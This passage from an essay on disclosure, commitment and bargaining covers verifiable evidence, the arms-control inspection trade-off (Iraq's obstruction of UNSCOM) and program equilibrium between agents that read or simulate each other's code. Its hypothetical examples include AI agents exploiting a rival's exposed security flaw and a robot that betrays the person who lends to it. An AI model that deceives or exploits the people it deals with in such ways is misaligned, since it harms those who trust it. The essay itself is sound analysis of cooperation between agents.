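Now suppose a strong B can prove its strength without exposing anything A could attack. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of their paper on the two countries, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) conclude that a strong B will prove its strength, so A will treat a silent B as weak. A then offers 0.6 to a B that proves its strength and 0.2 to a silent one, and the two don't fight.

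However, a strong B gets 0.6 with or without the proof, so it has no incentive to show it. If every strong B stayed silent, A would go back to offering 0.2 and strong Bs would fight. That is also an equilibrium, and it would be the only one if showing the proof reduced B's payoff even slightly.

B gains from disclosing only if it gets a share of the saved cost of fighting. An equal split of that saving would give a strong B 0.7, so it would gain 0.1 by proving its strength. But A would have to commit to this split before seeing the proof, because afterwards it would prefer to offer 0.6.

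### Premises that can fail

Buyers can treat silence as bad news only if they know that the seller has evidence. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in 1985. Suppose half the sellers of each quality hold a certificate, and buyers cannot tell which half. Sellers of quality 3 or more show their certificates if they have them. Those of quality 1 and 2 hide theirs, so buyers cannot distinguish them from sellers without one, and pay about 2.57 for any silent seller's product. Similarly, if a strong B has proof only half the time and always shows it, a silent B is strong with probability 3/7. A offers 0.2, and a fight follows whenever B is strong but cannot prove it. This happens with probability 0.3, half the probability of a fight without disclosure.

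Disclosure must also be cheap, because sellers of lower quality may stay silent when it has a cost, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982. If a certificate costs 0.6, a seller of quality 2 keeps 1.4 by disclosing, but gets 1.5 if all sellers of quality 1 and 2 stay silent. In a second equilibrium, sellers of quality 2 disclose because buyers would pay a silent seller only 1. A strong B would pay at most 0.1 for proof, even if A had promised the equal split.

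A third premise concerns which types want to imitate each other. Every seller would like to pass for a better one, so buyers can respond to any vague claim by assuming the lowest quality that fits it, and no seller gains from that assumption. In a football penalty, by contrast, a kicker who plans to shoot left wants the goalkeeper to expect a shot to the right, and vice versa. Whatever the goalkeeper infers from silence, one of the two types is content to stay silent. Jeanne Hagenbach, Frédéric Koessler and Eduardo Perez-Richet showed in 2014 that a full-disclosure equilibrium exists if there are no such cycles, in which each type wants to pass for the next and the last for the first.

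For full disclosure to be the only equilibrium, the receiver must also be able to reward small improvements. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study receivers who have only a few possible actions. In one of their examples, quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes a premium bundle, which the buyer does when expected quality is at least 3/4. Every seller with quality above 1/2 can prove only that its quality is above 1/2. Average quality in this group is exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle from all of them. A seller of quality 0.95 already makes the best possible sale, so it gains nothing by proving that it is better than a seller of quality 0.55. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this example, but not the only one.

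### When the other side takes the whole gain

Unravelling starts because the best types profit from revealing themselves, but in many bargains they do not. Suppose a buyer's value for an item is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a seller to whom the item is worth nothing names a price. A buyer who proves its exact value is charged that amount and gains nothing. If all buyers stay silent, the seller charges 0.5, and buyers who value the item at more than 0.5 keep the difference. Buyers with lower values gain nothing from partial evidence either if the seller assumes the highest value consistent with it.

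Buyers can do better still by proving only that their value lies in a certain range. One range runs from 0.5 to 1, the next from 0.25 to 0.5, and so on, halving each time. In each range the seller earns most by charging the lowest value in it, so every buyer buys.

| What buyers prove | Buyers' average gain | Seller's average revenue | Share of buyers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0 | 0.50 | All |
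| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.25 | Half |
| A range | 0.167 | 0.33 | All |

All three are equilibria of the same game with the same evidence. Ali and colleagues prove a general result for games in which the sender never strictly gains by revealing its exact type. If two further conditions hold, then for any way of informing the receiver, some equilibrium gives both players average payoffs arbitrarily close to those it would produce. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that customers who could disclose such results would feel compelled to. In an application to insurance, Ali and colleagues find that voluntary disclosure to a monopoly insurer could leave customers better or worse off, depending on the equilibrium.

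B is in the same position as these buyers when A makes a single offer. If A assigned a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.6 to B being strong, this would exceed the threshold of 2/3, and A would offer 0.6 to a silent B. A strong B would then lose nothing by staying silent, and a weak B would get 0.6 instead of 0.2.

### Receivers who are not suspicious enough

Unravelling also requires receivers to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game between an informed sender and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. Senders' stated expectations about receivers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

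The senders were therefore responding sensibly to the receivers they faced. If buyers in the five-quality market paid 2.2 for a silent seller's product, sellers of quality 1 and 2 would both profit from silence. Those buyers would get an average quality of 1.5, so they would overpay by 0.7. They can learn from their losses if they find out the true quality each time and buy often enough.

The same failure occurs outside the laboratory. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, cite field studies by Alan Mathios (2000) on nutrition labels and by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) on restaurant hygiene grades that both found incomplete unravelling. They also cite experiments in which senders deliberately made verifiable evidence hard to interpret.

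### Committing to a disclosure rule

Senders in all these cases decide what to show after learning their type. In 2011 Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed a sender who commits beforehand to a rule for producing and publishing evidence, a problem they named Bayesian persuasion. For example, a judge has little reason to believe a prosecutor who wants convictions and can choose what to report. The same prosecutor can influence the judge by committing to a method of investigation and to publishing all the results.

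Suppose B's owner binds B to a rule before either of them knows whether B will be strong. The rule is that a strong B stays silent, while a weak B proves its weakness with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays silent. B is then silent with probability 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and a silent B is strong with probability 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. A is willing to offer 0.6 at exactly that belief, and we assume it does.

| B's disclosure | Probability of a fight | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
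|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Full | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| The committed rule | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The 0.12 that peace saves all goes to A under full disclosure and to B under the committed rule. The rule has to be binding, because when it requires a weak B to disclose, B gets 0.2 by complying and would get 0.6 by staying silent. If A expected B to break the rule, A would return to a belief of 0.6 and offer 0.2.

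B can sometimes achieve the same result without commitment. Suppose weak Bs differ slightly in their chances of winning, and each can prove roughly what its chance is. All but the weakest quarter of them can prove that they are not in that quarter. If strong Bs prove this and nothing more, A again believes that a B that gives this proof is strong with probability 2/3, and offers it 0.6. The weakest quarter cannot give the proof, so A can identify them by its absence. In the games that Ali and colleagues study, where types vary continuously, there is always an equilibrium in which the sender gets almost as much as it could by committing.

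Commitment does help when some types would abandon the rule to prove more. Suppose the seller in Shishkin and colleagues' example also earns a profit from selling the product without its add-on, equal to 0.6 of the profit on the bundle. Under the best committed rule, some sellers with quality above 3/4 would sell only the product, but without commitment they would prove their quality and sell the bundle. The seller's expected profit would then fall slightly, from about 0.613 to 0.609 of the profit on a bundle.

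Committing to publish one test may not be enough to persuade the receiver if the sender can run others in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies this problem with drug companies in mind. Put in terms of a drug, its numerical example has doctors who prescribe nothing if they put the probability that the drug is good below 1/3, prescribe sparingly between 1/3 and 2/3, and prescribe freely above that. These responses are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the company. If doctors initially put the probability below 1/3, the company does best with a trial whose favourable result raises it to exactly 1/3. But the company could then run a conclusive second trial in secret and publish the result only if the drug proved good. Doctors who suspect this treat the absence of a second result as bad news, so their belief falls below 1/3 and they stop prescribing.

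Dai and colleagues show that this problem arises only when the receiver is unsure how many extra tests the sender can run. If doctors knew the number, the company could run that many uninformative trials and publish them all, which would prove that it had hidden nothing. On actual reporting, Dai and colleagues cite a 2020 study of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to report results to US regulators, in which only 40.9 per cent met the one-year deadline. B's rule avoids the problem when A makes a single offer, because A never offers more than 0.6 and a strong B would gain nothing from further proof.

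### An experiment on rules and commitment

Fréchette and colleagues tested disclosure and persuasion together on 384 students at New York University. An urn held two blue balls and one red one. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour of the ball drawn, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced a plan for how often to send each message for each colour, then saw the ball and could secretly revise the plan. The message came from the announced plan with probability 0.2, 0.8 or 1, depending on the group. A higher probability meant stronger commitment, and at 1 the sender had no chance to revise. In half the groups, the sender could only name the true colour or send a neutral message, while in the other half the sender could also lie.

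A receiver who learns nothing should guess blue. With full commitment, a sender who can lie does best by announcing that it will say "red" for every red ball and for half the blue ones. A ball described as red is then equally likely to be either colour, which is just enough to make guessing red worthwhile. The sender wins two times out of three, compared with one in three if it were always honest. A sender who cannot lie can do equally well with a rule of the same form as B's, sending the neutral message for every red ball and half the blue ones, and proving the colour of the remaining blue balls.

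Commitment should therefore make senders more informative in the half of the experiment where they can lie, because without it nobody would believe them, and less informative in the half where they cannot, because without it they would disclose everything. Fréchette and colleagues measured the messages' informativeness as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of an ideally rational receiver, so 1 means full information and 0 means none. They used the last ten of 25 rounds, after participants had gained experience.

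| Probability that the announced plan applies | Sender cannot lie: predicted | Sender cannot lie: observed | Sender can lie: predicted | Sender can lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Both effects were in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted. Senders also revised their plans much as the theory predicts. When the announced plan applied with probability 0.8, senders who could not lie raised the informativeness from 0.83 in the announced plan to 0.99 after seeing the ball, while those who could lie lowered it from 0.43 to 0.02.

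With full commitment, messages were more than twice as informative when senders could not lie, although in theory the ability to lie should have made no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders who behaved as though they had no commitment at all. Such senders disclose everything when they cannot lie, but say "red" whatever the colour when they can. Making lies impossible may therefore make messages more informative in practice than the theory predicts.

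Receivers did not always act on good evidence. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego's (2022) *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* describes a simpler version of the experiment with 70 participants, in which senders had full commitment and could lie. When the sender's plan implied that the ball was at least as likely to be red as blue, receivers guessed red 62 per cent of the time after the message "red" but only 38 per cent after "blue". Some guessed blue even when the evidence left almost no doubt that the ball was red.

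## When the rival uses what it has been shown

So far, B has proved its strength without exposing itself to attack. But an agent that opens its code, weights or logs to prove one fact usually reveals many others, which its rival may use in the same bargain or long afterwards.

### What a rival can do with what it learns

A rival that learns the worst terms an agent would accept can offer only those, as the seller did to buyers who proved exactly how much the item was worth to them. An agent may also reveal its limit by accident. If it opens its logs to prove that its owner has the money for a purchase, the seller may find the most the agent is allowed to pay. If the seller then charges that much, the extra money moves from the buyer to the seller, and their combined gain stays the same.

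A rival may instead find a weak point and attack it. An agent that shows its code to prove that it keeps its promises might also reveal an unrepaired security flaw. An attack often destroys more than the attacker gains, so it leaves the two agents worse off together than an unfair price would.

Read access also lets a rival predict an agent's responses. A poker program that folds whenever an opponent raises by more than half the pot may do well against strangers, but an opponent who has read its code can exploit the rule in every hand. In bargaining, a rival with the same knowledge can tell which threats will work. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an article on the economist, illustrates how a party can suffer simply because others know that it will respond. Two people must meet to collect a prize, and one deliberately breaks their own radio so that it can transmit but not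 receive. That person waits on a hill, and the other, unable to negotiate, spends two days climbing it. An agent might protect itself by committing in advance to punish anyone who bullies it, but *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post about advanced AI, warns that two such agents could end up at war if they define bullying differently.

Finally, a rival can copy a secret technology. In a 1990 example from Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, Andrew Postlewaite and Kotaro Suzumura, a firm has a secret technology that gives it a competitive advantage. As DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise it, the firm also hides its other private information to protect the technology, and the outcome is inefficient. An agent that reveals a method cannot undo the disclosure after the bargain, as it could by repairing a security flaw.

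### A weak point in the running example

Suppose B has a weak point in one of two places, and A considers both equally likely. A can strike one of them, whether or not the two agents also fight over the prize. If A strikes the right place, it gains 0.05 and B loses 0.2, but A loses 0.1 if it strikes the wrong one. The war game in DiGiovanni and Clifton has the same structure. Its crucial assumption is that B cannot show its strength without also showing where the weak point is.

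If A struck without knowing the right place, it would gain 0.05 half the time and lose 0.1 half the time, an average loss of 0.025, so it does not strike. It would strike only if it thought one place was more than 2/3 likely to be the right one. Once B has opened its files, A knows the right place and strikes.

| What happens when B is strong | B's payoff | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| B stays silent, refuses 0.2 and fights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
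| B discloses, A offers 0.6 and strikes | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B discloses, A gives it 0.7 and strikes | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| B discloses, A gives it 0.7 and does not strike | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A strong B therefore stays silent and fights, even if A has promised it the equal split of 0.7. A weak B also stays silent, because disclosure would reduce its payoff from 0.2 to 0. A learns nothing from the silence, so it keeps its belief of 0.6 that B is strong and offers 0.2. A fight follows with probability 0.6, the same as if B had no evidence to show.

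Assume the deal gives a strong B a share equal to p, its chance of winning. B gets p − c if it stays silent and fights, where c is its cost of fighting, and p − L if it discloses and settles, where L is its loss from exploitation. B therefore discloses only if L is no greater than c, whatever its chance of winning. Here L is 0.2 and c is 0.1, so B does not disclose.

A larger share could compensate B for the strike. If A gave it 0.8, B would end up with 0.6, as much as it gets by fighting, and A would have 0.25 instead of 0.2. This works because the strike destroys a net 0.15, while a fight destroys 0.2. But A would have to commit to the larger share before seeing the files, just as it would to the equal split. If A can make binding promises, it does better to promise not to strike, which avoids the damage. A's ability to strike leaves it with 0.2 from a fight instead of 0.3 from a peaceful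 split. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that B disclose only if A has bound itself not to strike.

### Whether proof uses up an advantage

Sometimes B's strength depends on secrecy. Suppose B is strong because it has a surprise tactic, and A could prepare for the tactic after seeing it. If preparing cut B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5, A would need to offer only 0.4 instead of 0.6.

Participants in an early online discussion of bargaining between AI systems disagreed about whether such an agent could ever prove its advantage. One proposed that the two sides agree on a way to check the claim, and that the rival commit in advance to concede more if the check confirmed it. The agent would then get a share based on its original chance of winning, whatever the rival learned from the check.

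Others objected that B would weaken its advantage just by revealing that it had one, and that the advantage might be a way of cheating on commitments. A would also have to prove that its own commitment was real. If it did so by showing the source code of a successor built to keep that commitment, it would give away its own secrets. One participant concluded that both sides would have to share everything with a neutral arbiter that controlled all the relevant resources. Another suspected that agents without enough information to avoid a fight might also lack what they needed to agree to exchange information.

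The proposal is sound if A's commitment is binding and B can verify it, but the objections show that those conditions are hard to meet. The worry behind these objections also appears in formal models of war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites work by Slantchev (2010) and David Lindsey (2015) showing that a state may hide its strength, even if this leads to war, because its opponent would otherwise take effective countermeasures.

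### Transparency and security in arms control

States face B's problem when they negotiate limits on weapons. Arming is expensive and both sides would often gain by agreeing to do less of it, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors would learn too much. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete in their view because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

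In their model, two states, A and B, bargain repeatedly over a disputed good. A makes the offers, and B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, B's prospects in a conflict improve and A must offer it more. B's openness makes A more likely to detect the investment, but may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. Without a deal, B stays closed and invests, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race.

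A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A's chance of detecting cheating must be high enough to deter B from cheating. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

Suppose that, in a one-period version, a deal would leave each side 0.1 better off than conflict. B would gain 0.4 over conflict if it armed undetected, and nothing if A caught it. B complies if 0.4 times its chance of escaping detection is at most 0.1, so A must catch at least 75 per cent of violations. Now suppose that access good enough to catch every violation would also raise A's payoff from conflict by 0.12, and that more limited access would raise it in proportion to the share of violations caught. A keeps the deal as long as this increase is no more than 0.1, so any detection rate between 75 and 83 per cent supports a deal. If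 full access raised A's conflict payoff by 0.25 instead, A would keep the deal only at detection rates up to 40 per cent, which is too low to deter B. No level of access would then support a deal, even if the two sides divided their joint gain of 0.2 differently.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use beyond whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however much B stood to gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, A would know at once if B started to arm and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so A would lose nothing by trying one. In their model, secrecy about arming causes conflict only if A also cannot commit to not exploiting what it sees.

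The trade-off is worse when inspectors must look for a small activity among many other secrets. They could check a ban on producing fissile material, the fuel of nuclear weapons, by visiting a few large plants. But they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into weapons, because the work is quick and easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing.

### Iraq's weapons inspections

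After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors from a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it continued to obstruct the inspectors.

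Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam's fear for his own safety. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but a search would also have revealed how his guards protected him. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

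*Saddam's Trap* (Ritter, 1998) described the dispute over these "sensitive sites" while it was going on. Iraq claimed that the sites concerned its national security, while the inspectors believed that they held documents and material related to weapons production, and a single building could hold both kinds of secret.

American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it still had weapons work to hide. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq*, written before the 2003 invasion, similarly described seven years of obstruction as "all aimed at protecting" weapons programmes. This is the same inference from silence that makes sellers disclose, but it is valid only if an innocent party would have let inspectors in. In the running example, A knows that a strong B also has reason to stay silent, so A avoids this mistake. Coe and Vaynman report that some intelligence analysts did point out Saddam's concern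 for his security, but that the United States was largely unaware of how pressing it was.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. The evidence for Saddam's motive is stronger than the evidence for this counterfactual. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro had argued that no inspections could prove that Iraq had stopped pursuing weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost. But the group searched the country after the invasion had toppled Saddam, so its success does not show what inspectors could have established while he was in power.

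Coe and Vaynman report that Koblentz found ample evidence against another common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons, and none for it. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* credits UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency with removing most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities without Iraq's full cooperation. But inspections with limited access could not convince the United States that Iraq had disarmed.

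### How much the trade-off explains

Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in the arms races before the Second World War and during the Cold War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit armies or air forces, because that would have required inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. British ministers also worried that France would see that Britain could not keep its promise to defend France. This second worry is the ordinary reason a weak type stays silent, so Britain had more to fear than a rival exploiting honest evidence.

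The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman conclude only that the trade-off may explain a substantial portion of the failures to control arms.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a refined version of the theory on 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an observer can distinguish each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used across the armed forces and the economy. States have reached almost no agreements on technologies that are hard to distinguish and have many uses, such as drones and cyber weapons. Nuclear technology is also hard to distinguish, but it has fewer uses, so inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets and states have accepted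 intensive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe hold other influences constant and do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

Other scholars put more weight on what states want. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, holds that China and Russia do not want the stability that the United States seeks, so meaningful agreements are impossible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points to the lack of a recent crisis alarming enough to motivate negotiators. Coe and Vaynman answer part of this criticism by noting that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. But their model assumes that a mutually beneficial deal would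 exist if monitoring were safe, which Trachtenberg denies.

How much monitoring is enough is also partly a political question. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither followed from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

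### Showing in return

Even if A opened its files too, disclosure might leave B worse off than fighting. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both sides arm and monitor each other, and their main results still hold. In the running example, suppose A has the same kind of weak point as B and both agents disclose. Each gains 0.05 by striking, whatever the other does, so in a single encounter both strike and each loses 0.15 on balance. B loses less than it would if only A could strike, but more than the 0.1 it loses by fighting.

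Mutual access protects B only if A expects B to strike only if A strikes first. That is more plausible if the two agents will meet again and B could still respond after A's first strike.

Equal access can also expose one side more than the other. During the Cold War, American officials favoured inspections because they believed their country's openness already put it at a disadvantage. The more closed Soviet Union resisted inspections. In 1951 the CIA analysed which side would gain more military advantage from what inspectors learned incidentally.

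If B opens its files first, A can read them and keep its own closed. A simultaneous exchange prevents this only if something forces both sides to release genuine files at the same moment. Otherwise, each side does best by withholding its own files while reading the other's. Even a simultaneous exchange doesn't stop either side from striking afterwards.

### Showing less

If B could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, L would be zero and the danger would disappear. Negotiators achieved something close to this in the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections at any time and place, but the Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept them either. Coe and Vaynman recount that in the second round of talks the United States proposed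 access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their own military opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

Partial disclosure fails when an agent cannot separate the evidence from the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a neural network without cleanly separated modules, whose owner might have to reveal all its parameters to prove anything about it. Technical proofs that reveal only a single fact could help. They would not help a buyer that has to prove the most it can pay, because the seller would exploit that fact.

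B could also release its evidence in stages and stop if A misuses any of it, but records that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose B releases a record that raises the probability A assigns to the correct location of the weak point from 0.5 to 0.6. A still does not strike, because it needs a probability above 2/3. A second, independent record of the same quality raises the probability to about 0.69, and A strikes. A may also behave well through the early stages because it is waiting for the decisive one.

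Daley describes the same danger in a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. A series of summary reports on chip use might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially if the rival combined them with data on power consumption, satellite images and hiring. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. The inspected side, fearing this, would share less, which would leave the rival less certain and make it demand more.

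A third party could inspect B and tell A only whether B is strong. In principle this avoids the trade-off, but A must trust the inspector to report unwelcome facts about B, and B must trust that nothing else will reach A. UNSCOM lost Iraq's trust on the second point. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, the United States and the United Kingdom then used an UNSCOM report on Iraq's non-compliance to justify bombing the country, before the Security Council could discuss it. Iraq refused to let the inspectors return or to cooperate with the body that replaced UNSCOM. Software agents could use a program as the inspector and delete it after it reports, but B would still need evidence that A had not altered the program and that no copy survived.

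## Agents that read or simulate each other

Once A and B have both opened their files and each can attack the other's weak point, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −0.2, 0.05 |
| A strikes | 0.05, −0.2 | −0.15, −0.15 |

Both agents strike, although both would prefer peace, and neither could rely on the other's promise to hold back. But if each agent can read the other's program before either acts, it can base its action on what it reads.

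### From conditional promises to programs

A natural promise is "I will hold back if you do, and strike if you strike". Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, explain why such promises may not settle what happens. If both agents make this one, they could both hold back or both strike, and either outcome would be consistent with their promises. If one agent promises to copy the other and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions is consistent with both promises. Bastianello and Ismail therefore add a rule that when several outcomes are consistent, the players get the one that is best for both, and if there is no such outcome, they get the worst payoff in the game.

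In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz describes a game in which each of two players submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and returns an action. Neither player can change its program afterwards, so the two programs determine the outcome, provided that both halt. They form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

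These models assume that both sides know all the payoffs. An agent with private information, such as B's strength, also needs a way to disclose it.

### A program that trusts only its copy

Tennenholtz's best-known program compares the other program's text with its own. It holds back if the two are identical and strikes otherwise. If A and B both submit it, they get peace and a payoff of 0. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program strikes, and the player that switched gets at most −0.15. Neither gains by switching, so peace is a program equilibrium.

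Tennenholtz showed that the same method can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself, a kind of result economists call a folk theorem. However, the bad outcome remains possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium. If A submits a program that always strikes, B can do no better than to do the same.

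The copy-only program is also brittle. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two otherwise identical programs strike each other. Agents from different developers would have to agree on the exact text in advance. If several deals were better than fighting, each side would want the text that led to the deal it preferred.

### Programs that look for a proof

In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that examine how their opponent will behave. One program of this type, which Andrew Critch and colleagues call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a formal proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will hold back against it. If it finds one, it holds back; otherwise it strikes. No opponent can exploit DupocBot if its proof system proves only true statements, because it never holds back without a proof that the other program will too.

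When DupocBot meets its own copy, each holds back only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Despite this circularity, both find a proof if the length limit is high enough, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

If a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S itself. This result is Löb's theorem, and the argument for it uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L has a proof, then S is true".

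1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof and so prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof of S.
2. The system can carry out step 1 itself, so it can prove "if L has a proof, then S has a proof".
3. It can also prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". Combining the two gives "if L has a proof, then S is true".
4. That sentence is L, so the system has proved L. By step 1 it can now prove S.

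For DupocBot, S is the statement "DupocBot holds back against its copy". If S has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and hold back, which makes S true. The proof system can establish this from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works with a high enough limit on proof length. Unlike Tennenholtz's program, DupocBot can cooperate with programs whose text differs from its own.

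The outcome depends heavily on the default action. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses the rule, holding back unless it can prove that the other program will strike. Two copies of it strike each other, although the rule sounds more trusting. Because the copies are identical, a proof that one strikes would make both strike, and Löb's theorem therefore guarantees that each finds such a proof.

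DupocBot also holds back against a program that would never strike anyone. Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot takes advantage of such programs, because it holds back only if it can also prove that its opponent would strike a program that always strikes.

Searching through every proof up to a useful length is possible in principle but takes far too much computation, so Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what these programs do instead of running them.

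### Copying what the other program would do

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses simulation instead of proof. Its program usually simulates the other program playing against it and copies the other's move, but with a small probability it cooperates immediately without simulating anything. Without that chance of stopping, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

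Suppose this probability is 1 per cent. When two copies meet, each layer of simulation has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, so the chain is certain to end. It takes 100 runs on average, and only about 1 chain in 150 takes more than 500. The program in the deepest layer holds back, and each program above copies the one below it, so the real agents always hold back.

An opponent that always strikes gains 0.05. Its simulated copy receives the same input and strikes too, so Oesterheld's program strikes back 99 per cent of the time, and the opponent loses an average of 0.198 as a result. The opponent ends up with −0.148, compared with 0 if it had held back. Oesterheld's program ends up with −0.1505, only 0.0005 less than if it had always struck. An opponent that strikes only some of the time still loses on average, because its gain and its punishment shrink in proportion.

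A smaller probability of holding back unconditionally would reduce this small loss further but lengthen the chain, to an average of 1,000 runs at 0.1 per cent. Halting also depends on the opponent. If an opponent simulated Oesterheld's program twice before acting, the number of simulations could double at each layer, and with a probability of 1 per cent the simulations would almost never finish. A practical version would need a time limit and a rule for what to do when time ran out.

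### Paying to simulate the other side

In the cases above, both programs could examine each other without giving up any payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must give up some payoff to do so. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and chooses its best response. The simulated player cannot tell whether it has been simulated, or at least cannot react to this.

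*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a trust game in which Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either invest it and share the profit or steal it. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
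| Alice trusts blindly | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then trusts or walks away | 18, 20 | −2, 0 |

Without simulation, a robot that Alice trusts does better by betraying her, so she walks away. When she can simulate the robot, it is still not an equilibrium for her always to do so and for Bob always to send an honest one. If the robot were certain to be honest, Alice would save the 2 by trusting it without simulating it, and Bob would then want to send a thief.

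In the equilibrium with simulation, each player randomises in proportions that leave the other indifferent between two choices. An honest robot always earns Bob 20. A thief earns him 100 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, so he is indifferent when she trusts blindly 20 per cent of the time and simulates the other 80 per cent. If the robot is a thief with probability d, blind trust earns Alice 20 − 120d and simulation earns her 18 − 20d. These are equal when d is 0.02, so Bob sends a thief 2 per cent of the time.

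Alice then expects 17.6 and Bob expects 20, compared with nothing for either if she walks away. A theft succeeds only when Bob sends a thief and Alice trusts it blindly, which happens in 1 case out of 250. Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 example follows the same pattern. Honoured trust pays 25 each, theft pays 150 and simulation costs 7. Alice simulates five times in six, and the robot betrays her 7 per cent of the time.

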